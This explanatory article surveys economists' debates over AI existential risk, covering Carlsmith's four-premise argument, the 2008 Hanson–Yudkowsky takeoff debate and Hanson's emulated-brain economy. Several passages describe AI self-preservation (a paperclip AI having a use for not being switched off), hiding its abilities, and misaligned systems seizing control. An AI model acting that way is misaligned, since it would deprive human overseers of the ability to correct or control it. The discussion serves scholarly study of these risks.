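# Economists' debates over AI doom and the demand for a formal model of catastrophe

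## Who was arguing, and the ideas the dispute rests on

Since 2008 a small group of economists has disputed the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may destroy humanity. For years the exchange stayed on a few blogs. It reached a wider audience in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when economists with large followings complained that the claim had no formal model behind it, no support in market prices and no precedent in the history of technology. In this dispute, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A person's "p(doom)" is the probability they assign to AI causing such a catastrophe.

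### The two sides

The three economists who have argued longest all come from George Mason University in Virginia. Tyler Cowen directs the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre there, and co-founded the blog Marginal Revolution. Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* reports that he told an interviewer he had never been convinced AI would rise up and destroy the world. But Cowen (2023) called AI a transformational advance and recommended "radical agnosticism" about where it would lead, and in 2026 he wrote in The Free Press that not much could stop or significantly slow it.

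Robin Hanson has argued since 2008 that AI will advance gradually and across many firms. He is also known for his work on the economics of brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains detailed enough to think and work as those people would. Bryan Caplan settles disagreements by betting on them. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he called the fear of AI "fanciful", and in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he predicted that AI would resemble electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect.

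Growth economists, who study why living standards rise over the long run, joined the debate later. They include Charles Jones of Stanford, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner. The newsletter Faster, Please! discussed Growiec and Prettner's paper "The Economics of p(doom)" at length. These economists mostly assume that extinction is possible and ask what follows from that.

The risk proponents, on the other side, argue that the probability of AI catastrophe is high enough that policy should change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has argued this the longest and most starkly, and he regards catastrophe as the default outcome. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts his p(doom) at about 20 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has answered Cowen in detail. Yudkowsky and Alexander differ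 widely, so an economist who refutes one has not necessarily refuted the other.

### The argument in four premises

In March 2016 Caplan asked people with one favourite disaster why the other disasters did not keep them awake too. Yudkowsky (2016) replied with a numbered list and asked Caplan which item he thought was false. That is a good way to run the argument, and a shorter list will do for most of what economists have said about it:

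1. Someone builds very capable AI: systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans of their own.
2. These systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers and users did not intend.
3. The misaligned systems gain the means to take control.
4. Nobody stops them in time.

If all four hold, humans permanently lose control of their future, and may lose their lives.

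The usual argument for premise 2 starts from what Yudkowsky calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so an intelligent machine is not necessarily benevolent. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it smarter will make it better at losing but will not change its goal to winning. The thesis shows only that misalignment is possible. To argue that it is likely, risk proponents add that developers select systems by their measured behaviour and cannot directly inspect or set their underlying goals.

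Premise 3 depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. In Yudkowsky's stock example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips has a use for resources, self-improvement and not being switched off, even though it has no hatred of people. Philosophers have challenged this step more forcefully than economists have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) grants that the idea has weaker and stronger versions, but argues that its leading defences do not establish one strong enough to imply that humanity would be permanently disempowered.

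For premise 4, Yudkowsky compares aligning AI to launching a space probe towards Neptune. Engineers can send a software fix to a distant probe, but not if the fault is in the antenna that receives it. Carlsmith is less sure that a mistake would be final. He expects smaller failures first, and points out that people have held back from human cloning and cut back nuclear power after accidents. He worries that competition between AI developers would weaken the response, since caution would put a developer at a disadvantage to careless rivals.

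Carlsmith also put numbers on the steps, for the period up to 2070. He gave 65 percent to the arrival of the relevant kind of AI and 80 percent to strong incentives to build it, which together make up roughly premise 1. He gave 40 percent to the claim that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy (premise 2). Premises 3 and 4 correspond more loosely to his next two steps: 65 percent that deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and 40 percent that this grows into the disempowerment of nearly everyone. A final 95 percent covers the claim that such an outcome would count as an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have come true, so he could multiply them:

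0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5 percent to more than 10 percent. He called the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated his premises as a set of closely related claims and examined the evidence for some of them.

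Another difficulty is that people often compare p(doom) figures that measure different outcomes. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, Alexander imagines a point after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20 percent chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to. (He would say 50 percent if companies took only the precautions that ordinary commercial incentives encourage.) If those AIs spare humanity, he gives a 30 percent chance that human potential suffers permanent damage anyway, through half-aligned AI, an abhorrent regime or a war on the way. His well-known 20 percent therefore covers only elimination. On the broader definition of existential catastrophe, his numbers imply 44 percent, which is 20 percent plus 30 percent of the remaining 80.

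The economists object to the argument in different ways. Caplan doubts premise 1, at least for the coming decades. Hanson mainly disputes premise 3, because he does not expect one system to pull far ahead of everyone else. Cowen largely accepts premise 1. According to the Cato Institute, he signed the July 2026 statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. But he declines to pick a premise to deny, because he thinks arguing step by step about an unforeseeable future creates an illusion of predictability. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, observes that risk proponents share the great optimists' expectation that AI will accelerate in a transformative way, but then see a nontrivial chance of extinction.

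### What economists mean by a model

A formal model is a set of explicit assumptions, stated mathematically, from which conclusions follow. For example, suppose that at a price of *p* dollars, buyers want 100 − 2*p* umbrellas and sellers offer 3*p*. The two quantities match at a price of 20 dollars. If the government charges sellers a tax of 5 dollars per umbrella, sellers keep *p* − 5 dollars from each sale, so they offer 3(*p* − 5) umbrellas. The price rises to 23 dollars, which means buyers pay 3 dollars of the tax and sellers pay the other 2.

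Few people would have guessed that split. It depends on the numbers 2 and 3, which describe how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price, so a critic can measure those responses, change the numbers and see how the answer changes. The verbal argument that "taxes raise prices" is correct here, but it gives no amount and leaves its assumptions unstated. A forecast such as "Umbrellas will cost 23 dollars next June" commits the forecaster to an outcome, whereas the model gives only the price that would follow if its assumptions held. Good forecasters sometimes have no model, and a sound model can produce a bad forecast if somebody gives it the wrong numbers.

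Critics attack real models in the same way. In the economist William Nordhaus's model of climate change, the damage from warming rises smoothly with the square of the temperature increase, with no tipping point. Nordhaus told The Week, for its article *The deadly hidden risks within the most prominent economic model*, that this curve best fitted the available estimates. Someone who believes in tipping points may think the curve is badly wrong, but the disagreement is then about one line of the model. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes a podcast in which Cowen, with climate and COVID models in mind, asked people who warn of AI risk for an "actual mathematical model".

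Carlsmith's multiplication falls somewhere in between. Its steps are explicit and a reader can swap in other numbers, but the numbers are Carlsmith's judgments. An economist would expect him to derive the 40 percent for premise 2 from assumptions about what AI companies want and what safety costs them, and he does not.

### Three quantities for weighing the future

When economists do write models of AI and extinction, three Greek letters keep turning up.

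Time preference, written ρ (rho), is the rate at which people discount future well-being just because it comes later. At 1 percent a year, well-being a century from now counts about 37 percent as much as the same well-being today.

Utility curvature, γ (gamma), measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. In the standard formula, an extra dollar is worth *c*^(−γ) to a person who already consumes *c*. If consumption doubles, another dollar is worth half as much when γ = 1 (logarithmic utility) and a quarter as much when γ = 2. This matters for AI because a person with a high γ gains little from becoming extremely rich, and so has little reason to risk death for it.

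The extinction hazard, δ (delta), is the probability per year that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. At a constant δ of 1 percent, humanity has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. That is nearly the same number as for ρ, because the risk of extinction reduces the weight of the future in much the same way as impatience does. But ρ describes people's preferences and δ describes the world, so evidence about AI could change δ without changing ρ. A p(doom) of 20 percent, spread evenly over twenty years, amounts to a δ of about 1.1 percent. Risk proponents would object to the even spread because they expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of very capable AI.

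All three quantities affect the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Money that doubles its buying power in thirteen years has earned a real rate of about 5.5 percent a year. Caplan did this calculation when he worked out the value of his bet with Yudkowsky.

### Reference classes and takeoff

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of similar past cases, and the reference class is the choice of which cases count as similar. If AI is grouped with the printing press, electricity and the internet, the base rate of human extinction is zero, but the record looks much worse for the less capable party if the comparison is the arrival of humans among the other apes. Both comparisons have problems. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are far cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, and that chimpanzees had no say in how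 humans turned out, while people will have considerable say over AI. Yudkowsky objected to Caplan that a pattern found in balls from one barrel may not hold for balls from another. His point was that human brains did all the work behind two thousand years of progress. A base rate from that period cannot settle whether AI is different enough to break the pattern.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. It may be fast or slow, and local to one project or spread over many. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local takeoff driven by an AI that improves itself. Alexander estimates that once AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, there is a 25 percent chance that AI clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields will follow within a year, and a 50 percent chance that it will follow within four. Speed matters mostly for premises 3 and 4, since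 a slow takeoff gives people time to notice trouble and rivals time to catch up. Carlsmith's version of the argument does not require foom, so ruling out foom does not refute it.

A slow takeoff could still bring transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

### Timeline

- **2008:** Hanson and Yudkowsky debate sudden AI takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias.
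- **January 2023:** Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue from long-term real interest rates that markets do not expect transformative AI soon.
- **March 2023:** Cowen publishes *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on 27 March.
- **May 2023:** Cowen discusses AI risk with the economist Russ Roberts in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), released on 15 May.
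- **November 2023:** A column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) takes up p(doom) and cites a Stanford economist's study of AI's risks and productivity gains.
- **July 2026:** More than 200 economists and AI researchers, sixteen Nobel laureates among them, sign the statement announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).
- **Autumn 2026:** A former OpenAI and Anthropic employee gives the televised extinction warning that Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, disputes, and Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) describes AI risk as having gone mainstream.

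## The 2008 debate over sudden AI takeoff and what deep learning showed

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky used their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, to argue about how AI would arrive. They traded a few posts in June and then argued at length through November and December, with guest posts from James Miller and Carl Shulman. In June 2011 they debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an ebook of more than 700 pages that also includes a summary by Kaj Sotala and a new technical report by Yudkowsky.

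Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than people tend to remember. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, expected almost unprecedented impact and risk, and wanted somebody to work on making it friendly. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. In Sotala's summary, Hanson gives this less than 1 percent and Yudkowsky more than 10 percent. The difference is large enough to matter to anyone deciding what to work on, but it is hard to settle by waiting, because twenty years without such a jump need not have surprised either of them very much.

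### Yudkowsky's case for foom

Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours. He used "foom" to mean an AI so far ahead of everything around it that it could develop, in that time, technology that would take humans decades. His usual example was an AI that orders custom proteins over the internet from laboratories with a seventy-two-hour turnaround and uses them to build molecular machinery.

His argument starts with what does the improving. Natural selection built the human brain. Brains invented science, science produced knowledge, and engineers used the knowledge to build bridges. The later stages have sped up, but none of that progress has changed the brain's basic design, which is the same in an engineer as in the first farmer. Now suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI itself runs on the old algorithm, it can install the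 new one and use its better memory on the next job.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. An investor who spends the interest every year collects a total of *y* = *mt* after *t* years, which is a straight line. An investor who reinvests the interest gets d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which is exponential growth. He did not think anyone could write down and solve the corresponding equations for a real AI, but he inferred from the example that a long chain of such processes whose output feeds back into its first step should either peter out or grow explosively. Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could revise some of its own rules of thumb, petered out after a few rounds. For a self-improving AI to advance at a steady, human-looking pace, its returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, and Yudkowsky thought an AI was unlikely to pass through such a narrow "keyhole".

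To show that the takeoff would be local, he needed two more claims. The first was that only a few deep insights, about ten by his guess at Jane Street, separated the AI of the day from a working general mind. The second was that hardware was no great obstacle. He suspected that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind of roughly human ability if somebody knew how to write it. If both claims were right, a small team in a basement might find the last missing insight. Its lead would also last, because nobody could install the upgrade in a human brain, and rival AIs with different designs could not easily use it either.

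His favourite evidence came from biology. Chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA with humans and have nearly the same brain areas, yet they take no part in science or the economy. A fairly small change in brain design had apparently made an enormous difference.

### Hanson's case against it

Hanson opened the November exchange by asking his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists and that a company called UberTool wanted millions of dollars. UberTool has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

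Hanson then offered the closest real case he knew. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, long before most people had heard of them. But the team never came close to dominating anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

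Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had been too weak because his tools could speed up typing but not thinking. If a tool accounts for 5 percent of a team's performance, making the tool 50 percent better improves the team by 2.5 percent, which may be too little to lead to the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half of the performance, the gain is 25 percent. The arithmetic is sound, but it also implies that improving an AI that does only a small part of the work of AI research may not lead to the next improvement.

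Hanson also thought that Yudkowsky overrated design, and he compared a mind to a city. Land in New York is worth trillions of dollars because a great many people do a great many specific things there. A developer who laid out better streets in the desert could not expect the world to move in. Hanson argued that a mind is likewise powerful mainly because of its content, meaning the facts, routines and strategies it has picked up. However clever its design, an ignorant AI in a basement would be competing with everything that everyone else had already learned. He attributed humans' advantage over chimpanzees to language, which let people accumulate culture instead of losing it at each death, a gain that may have been available only once.

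Then there was competition. Hanson listed conditions under which the winner of a technological race wins by a lot. The margin grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if one victory makes the next easier. It shrinks if rivals can copy, share standards or need each other's products. He saw it shrinking over history. The first humans displaced their nearest relatives almost completely. When farming spread, it was closer to an even split between farmers who took over land and neighbours who copied them. Britain got rich from industry, but it needed trading partners, and they copied it as well. (He also used these episodes to estimate how fast an economy of emulated brains would grow.)

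Three episodes are a tiny sample, and Hanson called them only a weak guide, but he thought they were a better one than concepts Yudkowsky had made up for the occasion. Economists had tested their theories of growth on many cases, while nobody had tested Yudkowsky's theory of "optimization power" on any. When Hanson tried it on the three episodes, it didn't fit. If growth accelerates most when there is the deepest change in whatever is making the improvements, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but by his figures growth rates jumped by similar amounts in all three. Yudkowsky answered that growth rates are the wrong measure. A new kind of wolf that hunts 20 percent better but burns 10 percent more energy a day can replace the old kind and still leave fewer wolves in total. He added that economists had tested their theories only on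 people with ordinary human brains, the one thing that AI would change.

Hanson counted output and population as evidence, while Yudkowsky counted the quality of designs, which nobody has recorded. Each could therefore look at the same history and find nothing that counted against his view.

The audience at the Jane Street debate voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Before the debate, 45 people agreed and 40 disagreed. Afterwards, 32 agreed and 33 disagreed, and many more people were undecided than before. Hanson noted that he had gained relative to his opponent, and that contrarians usually do. When the ebook came out, a post at Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson, assuming superintelligence ever arrived, but expressed surprise that he found it plausible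 at all.

### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to put the question in terms an economist could work with. He proposed that the quantity that matters is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much ability an AI gains when it uses its present ability to improve itself.

He borrowed a symbol from nuclear physics. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces, so the reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If *k* had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, then, the time each round of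 reinvestment takes matters as well as whether returns are above the threshold.

In the diminishing case, each step in ability takes many times more work than the last, so *w* units of work yield log(*w*) units of improvement. An AI that adds this improvement to its own work gets log(*w* + log(*w*)) on the next round, and so on. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round yields 6.908, the second yields 6.915, and the third adds less than a thousandth of a percent to that. Yudkowsky called this the "intelligence fizzle". In such a world, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only a little more than one, and companies might not find them worth building.

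For the increasing case he used computer chips. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and suppose the engineers are then replaced by software running on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third 4.5, and the sum

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36

means that speed becomes infinite after three years. (If the engineers speed up continuously instead of in steps, it takes only about 26 months.) Yudkowsky did not believe the number. Physical limits would intervene, new chips need factories, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than speed. He thought the example showed only that a trend which depends on human researchers should break upwards once the researchers themselves improve.

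He attributed to Hanson a view between these cases, in which *k* is slightly above 1. AIs then make the whole economy grow faster, but each AI contributes only a small fraction of the progress it benefits from, so none gets far ahead of the others.

Each case assumes a rate of return, and it is hard to find out which assumption is true. Yudkowsky listed observations that point in different directions. Exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess programs' ratings. But evolution had not needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains had not become drastically harder to improve. He rested much of his own confidence on the second observation. That is a large inference, because an AI company's problem may get harder in ways that evolution's did not, and he acknowledged that the two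 difficulty curves almost certainly differ. He wanted each side to write down its return curves and say which ones history had already ruled out, and he left that as an open problem. The report only partly sketches the formal model of AI catastrophe that economists would later ask for, because it deals with takeoff and deliberately sets aside what goals the AI would have.

The debate is also useful because Yudkowsky spelled out what would make a takeoff local or global, and people can check most of these conditions without waiting for superintelligence. A takeoff is more likely to be local if AI designs are too different to share improvements, there are few leading projects, and those projects keep their research secret, and more likely to be global if designs converge, there are many projects, and laggards can catch up easily.

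### What deep learning showed

Deep learning trains large neural networks by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until the networks perform well on examples. It began to dominate AI research in 2012, a year before the ebook appeared. In June 2023 *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviewed predictions from the ebook that could be checked against later events. It compared the two men by whose readers would have been more surprised by what happened.

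AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, succeeded largely because running it on graphics chips let its designers train a much bigger network. From then until 2020, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months. This history fits Hanson's 2011 claim that AI mostly advances when cheaper hardware lets people "implement old methods more vigorously" better than it fits Yudkowsky's view, which implied that progress would come mostly from clever algorithms.

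One reader of the post objected that researchers in 2008 would have got further with today's papers than with today's chips. Another pointed out that a laptop can now run a respectable language model, so the hard part is finding the mind rather than running it. These objections have some merit, because algorithms have improved a great deal. But a laptop model is much weaker than the best ones, and a team still needs a huge amount of hardware to train either. This point favours Hanson, and it matters because a small team in a basement could not build a powerful AI without cheap hardware.

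**General learning versus hand-built knowledge.** After Eurisko, Lenat decided that AI programs learned slowely because they had too little knowledge. He started Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts by hand. In his December 2008 post "I Heart Cyc", Hanson found Lenat's view reasonable and expected that serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no knowledge, because its entries were English words in a tree structure and replacing them with random strings would have made no difference to the program.

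Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. It eventually grew to about 25 million entries, but modern AI doesn't use them. Hanson had already partly conceded the point by 2011, when he said that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

But Cyc was only one way of relying on content. Yudkowsky's best evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that in 2017 learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to do well without much content. The systems that later came closest to general intelligence used a great deal of it. Developers trained GPT-4 and similar models on a large part of everything people have written, and in Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model, more authors worked on the data than on the architecture. Developers have since added a lot of training by trial and error on problems with checkable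 answers, so the models no longer learn only from human text.

Yudkowsky seems to have been right about how machines acquire knowledge, and Hanson about how much of it they need. Yudkowsky also deserves some credit on generality, because Hanson expected many specialised parts and a single network now writes poems, contracts and software. Yudkowsky has gone further, recalling that he told Hanson a simple design can be general, since humans design cars without a special brain area for it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the ebook did not find the remark.

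No small project working in a basement has come anywhere near the frontier. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models close to it, and the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are some months behind. This looks like the world Hanson expected, in which leaders cannot get far ahead of their rivals.

But a lead of a few months, though short commercially, would be very long in a takeoff that lasts weeks. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky imagines a leading AI that is only seven days ahead when its progress turns steeply upwards, and that lead is enough. Two of his conditions for a local takeoff also hold at least in part, since there are only a handful of leading projects and they publish far less about their methods than they did ten years ago. The evidence favours Hanson on progress so far, but it doesn't show how large a lead would be enough in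 a takeoff.

In 2008 Yudkowsky concluded from the variety of AI designs shown at conferences that projects would hardly be able to trade improvements. He thought even two AIs with the same design would form their concepts separately and end up with thoughts in different languages. Hanson said that new technologies always start out in many styles and then settle on a few. He was plainly right about methods. Researchers settled on neural networks, and largely on one kind, the transformer, so a better transformer helps with speech, images and text.

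The evidence on whether AI systems can share what they have learned is less clear than the 2023 post suggested. The post also gave Hanson this point, partly because researchers can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their internal numbers. Critics answered that this generally works only for networks that started from a common ancestor, and that companies mostly retrain their models and discard the old ones. Others replied that people do transfer abilities between language models by training one on text generated by another. That is less direct than the exchange the two men had in mind, so neither wins the point.

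### Who came off better

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, and attributes this to his preference for concepts that have already yielded successful predictions. A reader who gave a lot of weight to Cyc could call the debate a draw.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, had reached a similar position in 2022. He did not think Hanson had performed well, given what Hanson had said about Cyc and specialised parts. But he thought Hanson's general emphasis on computing power and content was more accurate, and that Yudkowsky's arguments had never been strong enough to justify much confidence that a team would take over the world from its basement. Many experts had since moved towards Yudkowsky's level of worry, but Garfinkel did not think this showed that Yudkowsky's early warning had been well calibrated. As a comparison, he imagined someone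 who in 2020 had put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50 percent. Most people raised their estimates after Russia invaded Ukraine, but they stayed far below 50 percent.

Yudkowsky, however, said in late 2021 that later events had favored his view over Hanson's. He relies heavily on Go, where programs went from never having beaten a professional to being far better than any human in about two years. He had not expected such speed himself, and took this to mean that reality was even further from Hanson's view than his own was. The programs did improve astonishingly fast, but they did so at Go, with the resources of one of the world's richest companies, and they did not go on to improve themselves at anything else.

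Nobody can properly score the predictions in this debate, for a reason Hanson gave at the time in a comment about someone else's failed predictions. To judge a forecaster, he wrote, one needs a probability for each item and a rival forecast of the same items. Apart from the figures of 1 and 10 percent, he and Yudkowsky gave almost no probabilities. Their views did shift a little. By 2013 the progress of open-source chess programs had persuaded Yudkowsky that an ecology of AIs that share their improvements was "not completely unthinkable", though he still expected one project to win.

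### Christiano and the evidence up to late 2026

Hanson had expected brain emulations to come before other advanced AI, and as that became less likely, his version of gradualism attracted less interest. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, offered a successor in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He accepted that AI would transform the economy, probably soon after it began to improve itself, but he expected a run-up that everyone could see. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the test Christiano proposed. World output now takes about 25 years to double, and Christiano predicts that it will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That means annual growth would average about 19 percent over four years before it first reached 100 percent. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance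 in three, far more than Hanson ever did.

Christiano's main reason is that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and people will use the mediocre one. He answers the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution was not trying to produce scientists, so it left easy gains unclaimed for millions of years. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department, then sells millions of units as soon as it does. AI companies are always looking for useful abilities, so they should not leave such gains unclaimed.

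Yudkowsky doubts that the warning would be visible in economic output, because regulators might keep useful AI off the market until it was too late, and a capable AI might hide its abilities. Even smooth progress can feel sudden. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. A jump from 66 to 200 would change everything, while a jump from 5 to 15 would lead only to a minor paper.

World output has not begun either kind of doubling, so Christiano's test is still open. Tests of AI models provide better evidence. METR, which evaluates these models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The tasks are mostly in software. In March 2025 the figure for the best models was about an hour, and METR found that it had been doubling about every seven months. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled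 person a day or more.

This is much faster than most technologies improve, and Hanson saw little reason in 2008 to expect human-level AI soon. But progress has followed a trend, without a jump. Yudkowsky's analysis ruled out few outcomes, but according to Sotala's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky, it did not seem to allow for an AI that programmers push from roughly human level to slightly above it and that then keeps improving smoothly. Programming is the nearest thing to a test of this. Models already do much of a skilled programmer's work, and so far they have kept improving without a sudden break. Their abilities remain uneven, and Yudkowsky could say that they do not yet understand their own workings well enough for the explosion to start. Still, the trend favours the gradualists, and Christiano more than Hanson.

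AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that AI would feed back into its own development and suggests that the loop he described has begun. His own reply about Engelbart shows why the speedup may be limited. If writing code takes up half of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast, because people still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. For now, the loop runs through large companies with thousands of employees and enormous data centres, which supports Hanson's view of where it would take place.

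Whether the loop will eventually run away is a question that growth economists can state quite compactly. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *R* the amount of research effort, and suppose that

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, given that they partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software has the same effect as adding researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A* and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

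On these assumptions, Yudkowsky's keyhole is wider than he thought. If software starts out growing at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year and λ exceeds β by 0.5, the equation reaches infinity after two years. If λ exceeds β by only 0.1, that takes ten years, and a tenfold improvement in software raises the growth rate by only about a quarter. Economists would call both cases explosive growth, but they unfold over years rather than days.

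The equation also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. If more thinking is a poor substitute for more experiments, the supply of chips will limit the progress of even a very large population of automated researchers. Hanson made much the same complaint in 2008 about models in which only the researchers' speed matters. Nobody has measured λ, β or the need for chips well enough to say which way AI research will go, so the theory can't yet show which man was right on this question.

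### Takeoff is not the same as catastrophe

Hanson's better record on takeoff does not show that he is right about whether AI will destroy humanity. At the end of the Jane Street debate, Yudkowsky remarked that even a takeoff spread over the whole economy would leave behind those with biological brains, which nobody can upgrade. He developed the point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, arguing that AIs that trade improvements with one another have little reason to invest in humans, who would be like the inhabitants of a poor country that has shut out foreign capital. A local takeoff has a single winner that takes everything, but in a global one, a few friendly AIs among many could still secure something for people if somebody first works out how to build them.

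A foom would not have to end badly either. Yudkowsky wrote in the same report that whether a very powerful AI is good or bad depends strictly on its goals.

The evidence since 2008 bears mainly on the third and fourth premises. It makes it less likely that one system will gain the means to take control before others notice or catch up. It has little bearing on whether the systems are misaligned. If several companies build misaligned systems by similar methods, having no company far ahead of the others offers little protection.

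## Robin Hanson's economy of emulated brains

Long before he argued with Yudkowsky about foom, Hanson described a future in which billions of competing machines do nearly all the work and none of them takes over the world. He first set it out in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay for the magazine *Extropy*. He built a growth model around machine workers in 1998 and wrote a book about the whole scenario, *The Age of Em* (2016). He called the simulated people "uploads" at first and "ems" later.

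The scenario starts from a guess that intelligence is very hard to design but may be easier to copy. A programmer can move software to a new kind of computer without understanding how it works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) lists three technologies needed to copy a brain this way: computers fast and cheap enough to run the copy, scanners that record the type and position of every part of every neuron, and models of how each kind of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Hanson thought the computers and scanners might be ready within a few decades, but that the cell models could well take longer.

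### Wages when workers can be copied

Hanson guessed that the first em might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Each copy would also be fully trained from the start.

Suppose law firms would hire 1,000 contract lawyers at $100,000 a year, and would hire four times as many if the wage halved. At a wage of *w* dollars they hire

*L* = 1,000 × (100,000 / *w*)²

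Now suppose that one contract lawyer becomes an em, and that running a copy costs $5,000 a year in hardware, power, cooling and space. As long as lawyers earn more than $5,000, somebody can profit by adding another copy, so the wage falls to $5,000. Each lawyer then earns 95 percent less than before, but firms employ 400,000 of them, and lawyers' total pay rises from $100 million to $2 billion. If demand for lawyers later rises tenfold, so does the number of copies, and the wage stays at $5,000. Cheaper computers would lower it further.

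Most people would refuse to be copied on these terms, but Hanson's argument holds even if only a few agree, provided there are too many of them to collude. In the 1994 essay, an upload considers whether a copy's life would be worth living on the wage it could expect. If she thinks so, a lender pays for the hardware and the copy repays the loan from its earnings. Hanson later estimated that once about 1,000 people have been scanned and their copies compete for jobs, almost all wages drop to within a factor of four of the cost of the hardware. In the example, that means at most about $20,000.

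Ems would be poor in that they would spend most of their pay on staying in existence. Hanson still expected them to live in comfortable virtual surroundings, without hunger or illness, and pointed out that almost all humans and animals have lived near subsistence. In his review of the book for Econlib (2016), Caplan doubted that an American parent would be reassured to hear this about their child.

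The lawyers spend most of the $2 billion on computers, electricity and land, so that money goes to the owners of those things, who in Hanson's scenario are at first human.
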